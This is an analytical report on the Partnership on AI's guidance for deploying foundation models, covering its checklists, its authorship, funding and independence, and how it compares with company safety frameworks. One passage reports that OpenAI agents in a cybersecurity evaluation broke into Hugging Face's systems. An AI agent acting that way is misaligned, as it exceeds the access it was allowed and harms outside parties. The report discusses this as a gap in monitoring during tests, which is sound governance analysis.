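The hosting service can remove the model, hide it from search results, or suspend the account that uploaded it. If it also runs the model for visitors, it can monitor their requests, but it can't monitor requests made to downloaded copies. Enforcement depends on user accounts, so it works better against uploaders than downloaders. The report suggests that hosts could check a model's documentation before accepting it, but warns that this is awkward for software that changes constantly and might make the host a publisher instead of a neutral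 platform.

The application developer comes next and has the closest contact with users. It can filter requests, detect forbidden images, give people a way to report them, and ban offenders. A developer whose app exists to make fake nudes will do none of this. Social media platforms can then still limit how far the images spread, but they are not among the four groups to which the report assigns safeguards.

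The scheme therefore works well when most people in the chain are careless, but badly when they are malicious. Srikumar and colleagues similarly distinguish "reckless use", which product-safety rules can reduce, from deliberate misuse, which may need public-safety measures outside the AI industry. In this example, the host is the best hope of limiting the abuse because it is the last organisation with control over the model and no stake in abusing it. Deleting the model won't recover existing copies, but fewer people will find it.

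Sharing responsibility also makes it easier to neglect. The July report cites research suggesting that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" in complicated supply chains, and recommends better documentation and communication between the actors. It doesn't specify who must act first when several share a safeguard. For example, three actors lead on incident reporting, so a victim could complain to all three and be told by each that another is handling it.

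### The November checklist against the 2023 list

The website's 19 guidelines for an advanced open model appear to be the 2023 text, since the site's only notice of an update is a link to the July 2024 report. The November checklist for the same combination has 15 safeguards and differs from the guidelines in more than length.

Much of the new guidance is for organisations other than the provider. Hosting services should moderate models, adapters and application developers should add measures for their own uses, and hosts and application developers should penalise people who break the rules. In 2023 PAI asked providers to look for bias in their training data, and it now also asks them to remove explicit, hateful and personal material. It suggests that they add fingerprints to their models and release them in stages, which it had previously advised only for frontier models.

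Nine of the 19 guidelines have no counterpart among the 15 headings. Parts of some remain in other items, such as a suggestion that providers open their training data to auditors. But the November checklist contains no advice for providers to test their own cybersecurity, set internal rules on when not to release a model, pay data workers a living wage, assess human rights impacts, or measure energy use.

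PAI probably didn't mean to drop these guidelines. The one on data workers is still in both frontier checklists, and making a model's weights public doesn't reduce the need to pay those workers fairly. More likely, PAI adopted a report about misuse without adding back what the report had left out. PAI doesn't say that the new checklist replaces the website's list, so the safest course for a provider is to follow both.

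The open checklist no longer separates baseline from recommended practices, although the two frontier checklists still do. Its surviving items now mix "should" with "can" and "could", so it is no longer clear what a provider must do to meet the guidance.

Second, the Partnership on AI (PAI) became more open about what doesn't work. In November it still suggested a licence against harmful uses, but wrote that such licences conflict with open-source norms and may push users towards less safe models. It treated tamper-resistant safety features largely as a subject for research, still at a "fairly early" stage. It also reported a suggestion that providers test open models to a higher standard than closed ones, because there are fewer remedies after release. This is a more accurate account of open models than the 2023 baseline, which called for tamper-resistant features that nobody knew how to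 build reliably.

The November text drops the baseline practice of notifying regulators and partners of critical incidents, which is harder to defend than the other changes. It keeps the reporting channels and the shared incident database, and adds possible protection for whistleblowers. Hosts and application developers should report severe misuse to the authorities, but the provider no longer has a general duty to notify anyone.

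### Models that stay inside the company

The checklist for frontier models in closed development covers models that a company builds directly into its products without releasing them. In its November post, the Partnership on AI said this practice might become more common, as it has with recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media.

Under the checklist's eight guidelines, the company should scan for new risks, develop the model in small steps, secure it, set up risk management, evaluate it internally, carry out red-teaming, treat data workers fairly, and measure environmental impacts. The checklist is stricter in some respects than the website's list for the same combination. The Partnership on AI now includes in the baseline a forecast of the model's abilities, a trial in limited environments, and red-teaming by outside experts, which was previously a recommended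 practice.

The checklist has no guidelines on monitoring a model in use, reporting incidents or decommissioning. This might be reasonable for a prototype that ten engineers are testing, but not for a model inside a product. If a company used an unreleased model to decide which customers' accounts to freeze, the model could harm thousands of people who had never heard of it. PAI seems to have treated these two situations as one. The document also prints the definition of restricted access where the definition of closed development should be, which adds to the confusion.

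In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to a report the following month by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Applied to that test, the closed checklist would have covered scanning for new risks, trying the model in limited environments first and bringing in outside red-teamers, but not monitoring the agents during the test or telling Hugging Face what had happened. The Partnership on AI's checklist for restricted access does include monitoring and incident reporting, but its monitoring applies to deployed systems, not to tests.

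### Revisions since 2024

The public pages of the Partnership on AI (PAI) show no revision to the guidance after November 2024. In July 2026 the guidance page still gave July 2024 as its latest update, and its update notice didn't mention the three checklists. A developer who selected an advanced model and open access would see the 19 guidelines for providers, but no list of duties for adapters or hosts. In its November 2024 announcement, PAI named AI agents as its next focus.

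Without revisions, the guidance also leaves open a gap that PAI's own staff had identified. In July 2024, Srikumar and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet spelled out the risk thresholds that might weigh against releasing a model openly, and noted that governments and companies at the Seoul summit had made shared thresholds a priority. PAI added no such thresholds to the November checklists.

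## Who wrote the PAI guidance, and how independent are they of the companies?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) wrote the guidance with a working group of 15 people, eight of whom worked for technology companies. PAI has some protections against any single company getting its way. It has fewer against several companies that want the same thing, and it has published too little about the drafting for outsiders to tell whether such a group got its way.

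### How PAI drafted the guidance

The steering committee began meeting in 2022, and a workshop with IBM followed in April 2023. That summer, PAI's staff, led by Madhulika Srikumar, developed the text in workshops and meetings with the working group. PAI took public comments on the first version until 15 January 2024.

The Partnership on AI names the members of the working group and their employers:

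| Employer | Members |
|---|---|
| Technology companies (8) | Joslyn Barnhart (Google DeepMind), Jerremy Holland (Apple), Reena Jana (Google), Jared Mueller (Anthropic), Joshua New (IBM), David Robinson (OpenAI), Harrison Rudolph (Meta), Jessica Young (Microsoft) |
| Research and policy institutes (5) | Markus Anderljung (Centre for the Governance of AI), Carolyn Ashurst (Alan Turing Institute), Anthony M. Barrett (Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity), Yolanda Lannquist (The Future Society), Andrew Strait (Ada Lovelace Institute) |
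| PAI (2) | Kasia Chmielinski, Madhulika Srikumar |

Google and Google DeepMind have the same parent company, so the eight company members came from seven separate businesses. It makes sense to involve model providers in guidance addressed to them, because their staff know which tests are feasible. But companies had a much larger share of the working group than of PAI's membership, where nonprofits are in the majority. Supporters who cite the membership as evidence of independence are therefore not describing the group that worked on the text.

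The five working-group members from institutes study AI policy or security. Nobody in the group worked for a trade union, a patients' organisation, a consumer body or a civil-liberties group. The steering committee was broader, since it included Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Wafa Ben-Hassine of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. Ben-Hassine credits the committee with developing the guidance, while PAI says the working group had the main role over the summer. PAI counts more than 40 institutions as participants, but the working-group list names only 13 of them besides PAI. A reader can't tell what most of the others did, which could have ranged from attending one workshop to commenting on drafts for several months.

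PAI adds a disclaimer that readers should not take the guidance to represent the views of individual contributors or their organisations. This lets institutes take part without endorsing every compromise, and companies take part without promising to follow the result. Even if an institute's employee is on the list of contributors, the institute may not have been satisfied with the guidance.

The endorsements on PAI's website don't settle that either, because all ten people quoted held or had held a role at PAI. Six were current or former board members, two sat on the steering committee, and two belonged to the working group. Bhandari's endorsement is the most guarded. She calls the guidance a "critical contribution to public discussion", but only after saying that updated regulation is urgently needed.

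### What happened when members disagreed?

PAI's account of the process includes no rule for settling disagreements and no record of dissent. The rule matters because the same 15 people could write very different texts under different rules.

If one of the institutes had wanted two months of outside testing before any frontier release and the companies had objected, the eight company members could have outvoted everyone else, including PAI's staff, under a simple majority vote. If the group needed consensus, any member could have blocked the proposal. That power helps companies more than institutes, because a company can carry on as before when it blocks a new requirement, while an institute that blocks a weak text is left with no text at all.

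The third possibility is that PAI's staff listened to everyone and then decided. This is probably closest to what happened, since PAI says that it led the development and that Srikumar led the effort. In that case, the companies' majority matters less than whether PAI's staff were free to disappoint them.

Leibowicz did the best research on how PAI's groups work from the inside, interviewing 23 people about the governance of AI-generated media. Thirteen had taken part in PAI's oversight of a Facebook contest for software that detects fake videos, its voluntary framework for AI-generated media, or both. Seven of the 13 came from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten were policymakers who had taken part in neither.

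One industry interviewee was surprised by how hard it was to reach even minimal agreement among the companies, which makes it less likely that the eight company employees acted together. The companies' interests can differ. For example, PAI's advice to be cautious about releasing the weights of frontier models restricts a company that gives its models away more than one that sells access to them. So a recommendation that one company dislikes doesn't prove independence, because a rival may have wanted it. The same interviewee spoke of "how loud money is" in this field and how it changes priorities.

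Several interviewees from different sectors thought that trust between individuals could partly make up for this. A civil-society participant said that early and continuing conversations let people "stretch their institutional perspective". That may also be true of the deployment guidance, but it would be hard for an outsider to prove.

These interviews have limits. Leibowicz had led both of the projects she studied, neither of which was the deployment guidance. She also worked full time for PAI and knew several of the people she questioned. She discloses this and says PAI had no editorial control over the study. Several people declined to be interviewed because of constraints from their employers, and those who accepted had already chosen to work with PAI, which suggests that they saw some value in it. The critical remarks are probably the most reliable part, since neither she nor the participants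 had much reason to exaggerate them.

### Who pays for PAI

PAI's founding companies and Apple initially funded it with multi-year grants. It now relies on corporate and philanthropic donations. Each for-profit partner makes an annual contribution, while public-benefit organisations pay no dues.

The Partnership on AI treats its main corporate funding as general operating support, so a company can't tie the money to a particular programme. A company that wanted softer advice on external testing couldn't make that a condition of its donation. But it could give less the following year, and PAI's managers would understand that risk without being told.

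According to the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, PAI received $9.0 million that year and spent $8.4 million. Contributions made up 92.8% of its revenue and rent 5.8%, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page in a database of nonprofit tax filings. In 2023, when PAI wrote the guidance, it received $6.5 million and spent $8.0 million, leaving a deficit of about $1.5 million.

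Neither PAI's governance page nor its tax return shows how much of this money comes from technology companies. The tax return lists membership dues and government grants separately but doesn't distinguish companies from foundations. Leibowicz writes that a growing share comes from philanthropy but gives no figure. PAI recently announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropic leaders that started in October 2025.

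The tax return does show how concentrated the donations are. When a US charity calculates whether it has broad public support, it can't count whatever a large private donor gave above 2% of the charity's total income over five years. For PAI, that limit was about $701,000 for 2020 to 2024. The amounts above it added up to $15.0 million of the $33.3 million PAI received in contributions.

So more than 45% of the contributions came from donors who each gave over $701,000, since the $15.0 million excludes the first $701,000 from each of them. If there were six such donors, for example, they gave $19.2 million, or 58% of the total. The return doesn't identify them, and some may be private foundations. PAI's public support is 52%, well above the one third required to pass the public-support test, but that test measures how much a charity relies on a few donors, regardless of what business they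 are in.

At the end of 2024, PAI had net assets of $7.2 million, enough for roughly ten months of spending at that year's rate. It could probably survive losing any one company's donation, but losing several at once would be much harder. Companies would be most likely to leave together over a recommendation they all opposed.

### Who sits on the board

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit and not-for-profit organisations. The first board had six nonprofit directors alongside the founding companies, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. In December 2025, PAI's team page listed 17 directors:

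| Sector | Directors' organisations |
|---|---|
| Companies (7) | Amazon, Apple, Capital One, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Foundations, advocacy groups and policy institutes (5) | ACLU, Brookings Institution, Current AI, Ford Foundation, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation |
| Universities (2) | Brown University, University of Pretoria |
| Public broadcaster (1) | BBC |
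| Consultancy on technology and workers (1) | The Why Not Lab |
| No organisation given (1) | Lama Nachman, who was at Intel when PAI released the guidance |

The companies don't have a majority of board seats, even if Nachman's counts as one of theirs. But six of the seven companies develop foundation models, so they have a direct and fairly similar interest in guidance about them. The other directors' organisations work on subjects as different as disarmament, broadcasting and civil liberties, and may not all give this one much attention.

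The directors' powers are also limited. They approve PAI's overall research and strategy and vote on new partners, but PAI says they don't decide the substance or outcomes of individual projects. It says this is meant to stop them from dictating recommendations, including those that conflict with the founding companies' profits.

The separation was less clear for the deployment guidance. Holland, the Apple employee in the working group, chaired PAI's board when the guidance came out. He may have had no more influence than anyone else in the group. But PAI's chief executive answers to the board, so when its chair argues for a particular wording, PAI's staff have a reason to listen besides the quality of his argument.

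PAI's tax return counts 17 of its 19 directors in 2024 as independent, but this is weak evidence of their independence from companies. For tax purposes, independence broadly depends on whether the charity pays a director or does business with them, so an executive whose employer gives PAI large sums can still count as independent.

### Access Now's resignation and later changes

When Access Now left PAI in October 2020, it said in its letter that it had joined to change how companies behave, but had found that PAI did not encourage them to consult civil society "on a systematic basis". It also said that members' views differed so radically that PAI's publications were not useful to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and "red lines", meaning things that nobody may do, rather than an approach based on ethics, managing risks, or "sandboxing",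 which lets companies try out new technology under supervision.

The second reason is less damaging to PAI than it seems, because a group that wants to ban a technology will be disappointed by almost any body that includes companies selling it, however fair the procedure. The first reason is more serious, because PAI's case for mixing companies with charities depends on the companies listening to the charities.

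The guidance PAI published three years later only partly met Access Now's demands. It includes a guideline on human rights due diligence, which is close to one of the demands, but it has no red lines, since each company writes its own rule on when not to release a model.

Leibowicz responded to the criticism from inside PAI in 2025. She acknowledged frustration with PAI's closeness to industry, citing Access Now, but argued that many civil-society partners seek to work with companies because it improves the technical quality of their work. She also described tension over industry's role as typical of multistakeholder bodies. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the companies changed anything in response to those partners.

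Access Now and Human Rights Watch aren't on the partner list in the Partnership on AI's annual report for 2025. Human Rights Watch was a member in 2020, according to abangtechco's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), a blog's copy of the VentureBeat report. The list doesn't show why Human Rights Watch is missing, and it may have let its membership lapse. Companies have also dropped off the list, including the Chinese search company Baidu, which joined in 2018.

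Critics have not left PAI in large numbers, however. The 2025 partner list still includes the ACLU, the AI Now Institute, the free-expression group Article 19, and the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers had complained in 2018 that nonprofits had no power in PAI. PAI added 13 partners in 2025, including Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. That year it also set up SAIGE, a council of outside researchers, to help its work meet "the highest standards of independence and rigor". The council could influence future guidance, but it was set up two years too late to influence the first version.

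Free membership makes it easier for small charities to join, but it also means that PAI loses no income when they leave, though it does lose some credibility. When a company leaves, PAI loses the company's donation and perhaps the staff who explain how its models work. A civil-society participant in Leibowicz's study described both pressures. This person said that PAI "is ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought there was "just enough distance" between them, and that PAI understood it would have no purpose if it did too much of the industry's work.

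That second pressure works only if people notice when a charity leaves. Access Now wrote a public letter, and the press covered it. A charity that quietly stops attending meetings puts hardly any pressure on PAI, and small charities with few staff are the most likely to leave that way.

### Does the text show company influence?

PAI has published little about how the guidance was drafted, so the text itself may be better evidence of PAI's independence. It recommends that companies pay data workers above the local living wage, measure and report the environmental impact of their models, and consider the effects on people's jobs. Some of these measures cost money and don't make a model easier to sell. If PAI were only a front for its corporate members, one would expect the guidance to cover technical safety and little else. The broader recommendations suggest that people outside the companies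 had some influence on the text, or that PAI's staff held firm on subjects they already worked on.

Rivalry between companies can't explain requests that every company in the group would have disliked. Likely examples are an outside body with the power to delay a release, a compulsory safety case, or a right for external evaluators to publish their findings without the company's approval. The guidance includes none of these, and where PAI limits what a company may do, it usually lets the company decide where the limit lies.

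We would expect this pattern if the companies had shaped the text, but a cautious institute could also have chosen on its own to avoid strict rules based on poor tests, since auditing frontier models was still an open challenge. Comparing successive drafts would help separate the two explanations. If the April draft contained an outside veto and the October version didn't, it would matter who asked for the change. PAI could also publish the comments it received and its replies, as many regulators do.

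On this evidence, PAI is probably independent enough to ask companies for expensive or inconvenient things, as it did. It is much less clear that PAI could have asked them to give up control over whether to release a model.

### The people nobody consulted

Independence from companies doesn't guarantee that the people affected by AI models have a say. A working group made up entirely of academics would have no commercial interests but might still know little about a data labeller's work or a patient's worries. PAI calls its process "participatory", a word that two recent studies suggest using with care.

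In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what guidance says about consulting people with what companies do. They read 56 documents from 29 organisations, including PAI, but excluded documents by private companies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to redistribute power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

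The practitioners mostly consulted people for commercial reasons. Fifty-eight per cent had involved typical users, which helps to sell the system. Thirty-two per cent said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. Twenty-eight per cent said it affected the general public, but only 4% had involved them. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or affected people to decide what the system should be for, and most said that consultation came late, when there was already something to show. One had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that the managers cared only about bad publicity.

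The sample has some weaknesses, since the researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through a paid online panel, and these were AI practitioners in general, not staff at the few companies that build frontier models. The findings also concern products, not the drafting of guidance. But they show which requests a company would find easy. PAI's list for specialised open models makes it a baseline practice to provide feedback channels for application developers, consumers and other direct users, but only a recommended practice to seek the views of people whom a model affects indirectly. PAI thus made the common kind of consultation the minimum and left the rare kind optional. A more independent author might have done the reverse, since companies need less persuading to listen to their customers.

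Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than companies' motives. They reviewed existing attempts to involve outsiders in shaping foundation models, including paid ratings of a model's answers, public votes on the rules it should follow, and red-teaming by experts. They placed each on a scale from consultation, where people give their opinions, through inclusion and collaboration, to ownership, where people shape the whole process. Most were near the consultation end. Participants could suggest adjustments to a model, but had no say in whether a company built it, what data it used, or where it could be sold.

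Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. One is that large companies have little incentive to share control. They answer to shareholders, often deny responsibility for what customers do with their models, and fear that advisory groups will criticise them in public. The other is that meaningful participation depends on knowledge of a particular place or job, but a foundation model is supposed to work everywhere. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" is a better general principle for a chatbot than "conveying clear intentions". This problem would remain even if a charity or a government built the model.

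Looking for universal rules can also remove the most important disagreements. In one case that Suresh and colleagues discuss, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for its model. Its developers kept the principles with wide support and dropped more controversial ones, such as those on whether the model should put the individual or the collective good first. A mixed working group that looks for consensus could easily do the same. Everyone can support "adapt deployment plans accordingly", which stays in the text because it doesn't say how the plans should change.

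This argument may not fully apply to PAI, for two reasons. Suresh and colleagues were mainly writing about participation in building models, while PAI wrote advice for the companies that build them. People without technical knowledge can also contribute to some general rules. For example, a data worker can say what a fair wage is or how a complaints procedure should operate without understanding how a model works. The ceiling on participation is therefore higher for some parts of the guidance than for others, and PAI could have invited data workers' representatives into the working group without waiting for a better theory of participation.

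For the other parts, Suresh and colleagues suggest adding a layer between the general model and each product. In healthcare, for example, patients' organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to test software that writes up medical appointments, and share the results with every clinic. Each clinic would then decide with its own patients whether to use the software. A nonprofit, union or local government could run this layer, so the company that built the model would not have to agree to share control.

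PAI's 2024 work on the value chain goes a small way in this direction by giving adapters and application developers duties of their own. But it sorts people by their role in supplying a model, and the patient's only role is still as someone the model affects. A version for hospitals or schools would give more people something specific to say, and PAI already has partners who could help write it.

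## How does it differ from guidance that companies wrote themselves?

Guidance from the Partnership on AI (PAI) covers more subjects than the guidance companies wrote themselves. It asks providers to pay data workers a living wage, assess effects on human rights and report energy use, subjects that companies mostly leave out. Companies are more exact about the most dangerous things a model might be able to do, and many describe which abilities would lead them to add safeguards or stop work on a model. Authorship only partly explains these differences, because the texts also have different dates and purposes.

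### Four sets of texts without civil-society authors

On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published *Joint recommendation for language model deployment*, a short set of principles for companies that provide language models. It advises providers to prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and collaborate with stakeholders. For example, it recommends that they publish terms of use and enforce them with tools such as rate limits, content filters and approval of applications before launch.

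OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) presented its principles with statements of support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and researchers at two university centres. One of the researchers, Percy Liang of Stanford, called the principles a first step. He wanted more voices from academia, industry and civil society, and wrote that "the legitimacy of the process" matters as well as the result. PAI's guidance, released 16 months later, was the kind of document he was asking for.

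In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies made eight promises. They agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. They also agreed to publish reports on their models, research societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises about particular models apply only to generative models more powerful than the best then available.

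The third set is safety frameworks, in which companies set rules for severe risks from their own most capable models. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began to publish frameworks that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that existed in December 2025.

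The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, has published technical reports since 2025 on how to carry out such frameworks, including how to set thresholds and test for dangerous capabilities. The reports add detail to the frameworks but don't widen their subject much. PAI refers providers to the Forum for help with assessing new risks and evaluating models.

### The comparison by subject

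Except in the last row, PAI's column in this table describes its list for frontier models with restricted access. The Forum's reports have no column because they elaborate on the frameworks.

| Subject | PAI guidance | 2022 recommendations | White House commitments | Company frameworks (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | None, but providers test for such capabilities | None | None, but red-teaming covers biological, cyber and self-replication risks | 9 of 12 |
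| Conditions for stopping | Each company writes its own | None | None | 9 of 12 for release, 8 of 12 for development |
| Weight security | Security standards and testing from the start of development | None | Limit staff access and watch for insider threats | 11 of 12, often stricter for more capable models |
| External testing | Outside evaluation and red-teaming before release | "Broad input", but no outside tests | Internal and external red-teaming | Varies, often at the company's discretion |
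| Incident reporting | Reporting channels, and notice to regulators and partners | Publish lessons about misuse | Share information on risks and reward outsiders who find flaws | Not a common element |
| Labour in data work | Living wage, clear instructions, right to opt out, way to complain | Good working conditions, right to opt out | None | Not a common element |
| Human rights | Impact assessment before release | No assessment, but a ban on some discriminatory uses | No assessment, but research on bias | Not a common element, though two frameworks cover discrimination |
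| Environment | Measure and report energy use and emissions | None | None, apart from using AI against climate change | Not a common element |
| Open release | Caution for frontier models, separate list for advanced ones | Principles meant to apply, but based on hosted models | Release weights only intentionally and after considering security | A few companies mention it |

The counts in the last column come from METR's search for what the frameworks have in common on severe risks, so a company could mention energy use in its framework without affecting them. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework that METR counted.

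### Labour, human rights and the environment

Companies had thought about data workers before PAI published its guidance. In 2022, OpenAI and two other companies recommended that providers set high standards for the working conditions of people who review model outputs, and hold outside contractors to clear standards, such as letting workers refuse a task.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) also includes the right to refuse in its baseline, but adds pay above the local living wage, instructions tested for clarity, and a simple way to report problems. The pay is probably the most important difference. Letting a worker skip a batch of violent images costs a provider very little, but a worker who is paid by the task loses money each time she refuses. A living wage makes it easier for her to refuse, and the provider pays for it on every batch. PAI also recommends a pilot before each data project and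 asks providers to disclose new kinds of labour, such as red-teaming, as they appear. The White House commitments don't mention data workers.

PAI asks providers to carry out a human rights impact assessment before release, in line with the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and to pay particular attention to vulnerable communities. None of the company texts includes such an assessment as a general practice. According to METR, the Cohere and NVIDIA frameworks do list unlawful discrimination as a risk, but as a harm that a model's outputs might cause.

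The three companies' 2022 guidance was more specific than PAI's on one point. It told providers to prohibit spam, fraud, fake grassroots campaigns, and high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. PAI only asks for terms of use that prohibit "harmful applications", without naming any. The companies' list is slightly closer to the red lines Access Now had wanted, though it restricts only their customers.

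PAI asks providers to measure environmental costs such as energy use and carbon emissions, report them for both development and deployment, and consider them when making decisions about a model. The companies' own guidance has no real counterpart to this request. In the White House commitments, the signatories mention the climate only as a problem that AI could help solve. Google and Microsoft do publish company-wide environmental reports, but a small developer looking for advice on releasing a model would not learn from the company texts that energy use is something to report.

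### Thresholds and the safeguards linked to them

A capability threshold describes an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards if a model had it. One threshold in Anthropic's May 2025 policy was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

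For such a model, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and that its security could stop most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, from stealing the weights. If Anthropic could not meet these standards immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also stop training any model of comparable ability until the security was good enough.

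PAI asks companies to look for dangerous capabilities but does not link particular findings to particular responses. An outsider with access to Anthropic's records could probably tell whether the company had broken its policy. It would be much harder to tell whether a company had followed PAI's advice to adapt deployment plans "accordingly".

OpenAI avoided a problem in PAI's guidance, whose frontier type shifts as the models on the market improve. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that year is fixed, the threshold doesn't become harder to reach as rival models improve.

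Companies are also more specific about how securely to protect model weights. Google DeepMind uses numbered security levels based on work by the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 2 for a model that gives significant help with biological or cyber attacks, level 3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. PAI advises all frontier providers to set "comprehensive" cybersecurity standards and test them, whatever their models can do.

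The companies' exact rules are not always strict. xAI will deploy a model if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Meta promises strict protection against theft for its most dangerous models, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on release and can accept any remaining risk.

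Some of the promises counted as stopping conditions also look weak. METR counts NVIDIA among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but quotes only a line about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. Naver counts as having conditions for halting deployment because it wrote that "in theory" there may be cases in which it should not deploy a system.

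PAI is firmer than many companies about involving outsiders. It says every provider of a frontier model with restricted access should, as a baseline, let outside researchers test the model before release. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". PAI also tells providers to notify regulators and partners of critical incidents. xAI says only that it "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat, and Google DeepMind says only that it "aims" to tell governments when a model that has reached one of the company's thresholds poses an unmitigated serious risk.

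### Does authorship explain the differences?

Neither the 2022 recommendations nor the White House commitments include thresholds, so companies probably weren't naturally more inclined than mixed groups to write about them. The first company framework with thresholds appeared in September 2023, a month before PAI released its guidance and after most of the drafting, so timing explains PAI's omission in 2023 quite well. Timing doesn't explain why PAI still left thresholds out of its checklists in November 2024, whether by choice or by oversight, six months after 16 companies had agreed in Seoul to publish frameworks.

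Thresholds are not really a company idea, since METR, a nonprofit, proposed the frameworks that use them. PAI has also borrowed from companies. In its guideline on internal evaluation, PAI tells providers to minimise "potential sources of bias in training corpora", a phrase the three companies used in 2022. Its baseline on safeguards also includes three of the companies' four examples of enforcement tools: rate limits, content filters and approved applications. PAI may have taken these directly from the 2022 text or from common practice. Either way, companies were already recommending some of the same measures to each other.

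Companies leave labour, human rights and the environment out of their safety frameworks largely because they write these frameworks to prevent catastrophes. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on catastrophic risks, and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns.

Two other cases support this explanation. The 2022 authors all worked for companies, but they were writing general advice on deployment, and they included data workers. The workshop on open models that PAI held with GitHub in 2024 brought together a mixed group, but its task was narrower, and the resulting checklist left out living wages, human rights assessments and energy use.

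The White House commitments are the best evidence that authorship affected the content. The companies made them in the same summer that PAI was drafting its guidance, and most of those companies also had staff in PAI's working group. The commitments are broader than the safety frameworks, covering bias, privacy and AI-generated media as well as weapons, but they include nothing on the three subjects that PAI added. This suggests that involving outsiders changed which subjects were covered. But the commitments are also much shorter than PAI's 22 guidelines, and a government with its own priorities helped decide their contents, so either of these could also explain the difference.

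Purpose also depends partly on authorship, because the authors choose the purpose. Seven companies discussing AI safety with a government are less likely to bring up their own contractors' pay than a group that includes people who study contractor pay. Authorship probably had a real effect on the guidance about human rights and the environment, where no company text has anything comparable. It may also explain why PAI asks for a living wage as well as the right to refuse a task, but it explains very little about thresholds.

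### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Companies can revise their own guidance much faster than PAI has revised its. Anthropic (2026) logged eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. PAI expanded its guidance once in the same period.

Anthropic has loosened some of its rules. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval led to rushed and worse tests. In May 2025, it narrowed the group of insiders its security had to protect against. It has also tightened some rules. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

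The most important revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise from its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed in the first version to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of risk. Anthropic repeated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), saying it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

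Anthropic argues that total risk depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company therefore listed what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the second list alone. It acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

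Anthropic still promises to delay models it calls "highly capable" in two cases. In the February version, the term meant roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it believes it has lost its lead. It will also delay if its safeguards are weaker than those of competitors with such models, and it has strong evidence that all of those competitors have strong safeguards.

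Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with hardly any safeguards is two months behind. Anthropic's lead is too small to meet the first condition, and the rival's weak safeguards rule out the second. Anthropic would therefore have no commitment to delay when the pressure to release is greatest. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it would have that freedom without a policy. If its argument for going ahead relied heavily on the risks that competitors already posed, its board and the Trust would have to approve the decision explicitly.

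Anthropic's argument is serious, and PAI has no answer to it, since its guidance also works one provider at a time. Google DeepMind made a similar point in its framework, writing that the whole field must adopt the highest security level it recommends. But Anthropic's earlier promise mattered most in the case it has now excluded. Outsiders who relied on the promise had no say in the change, which needed only the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust.

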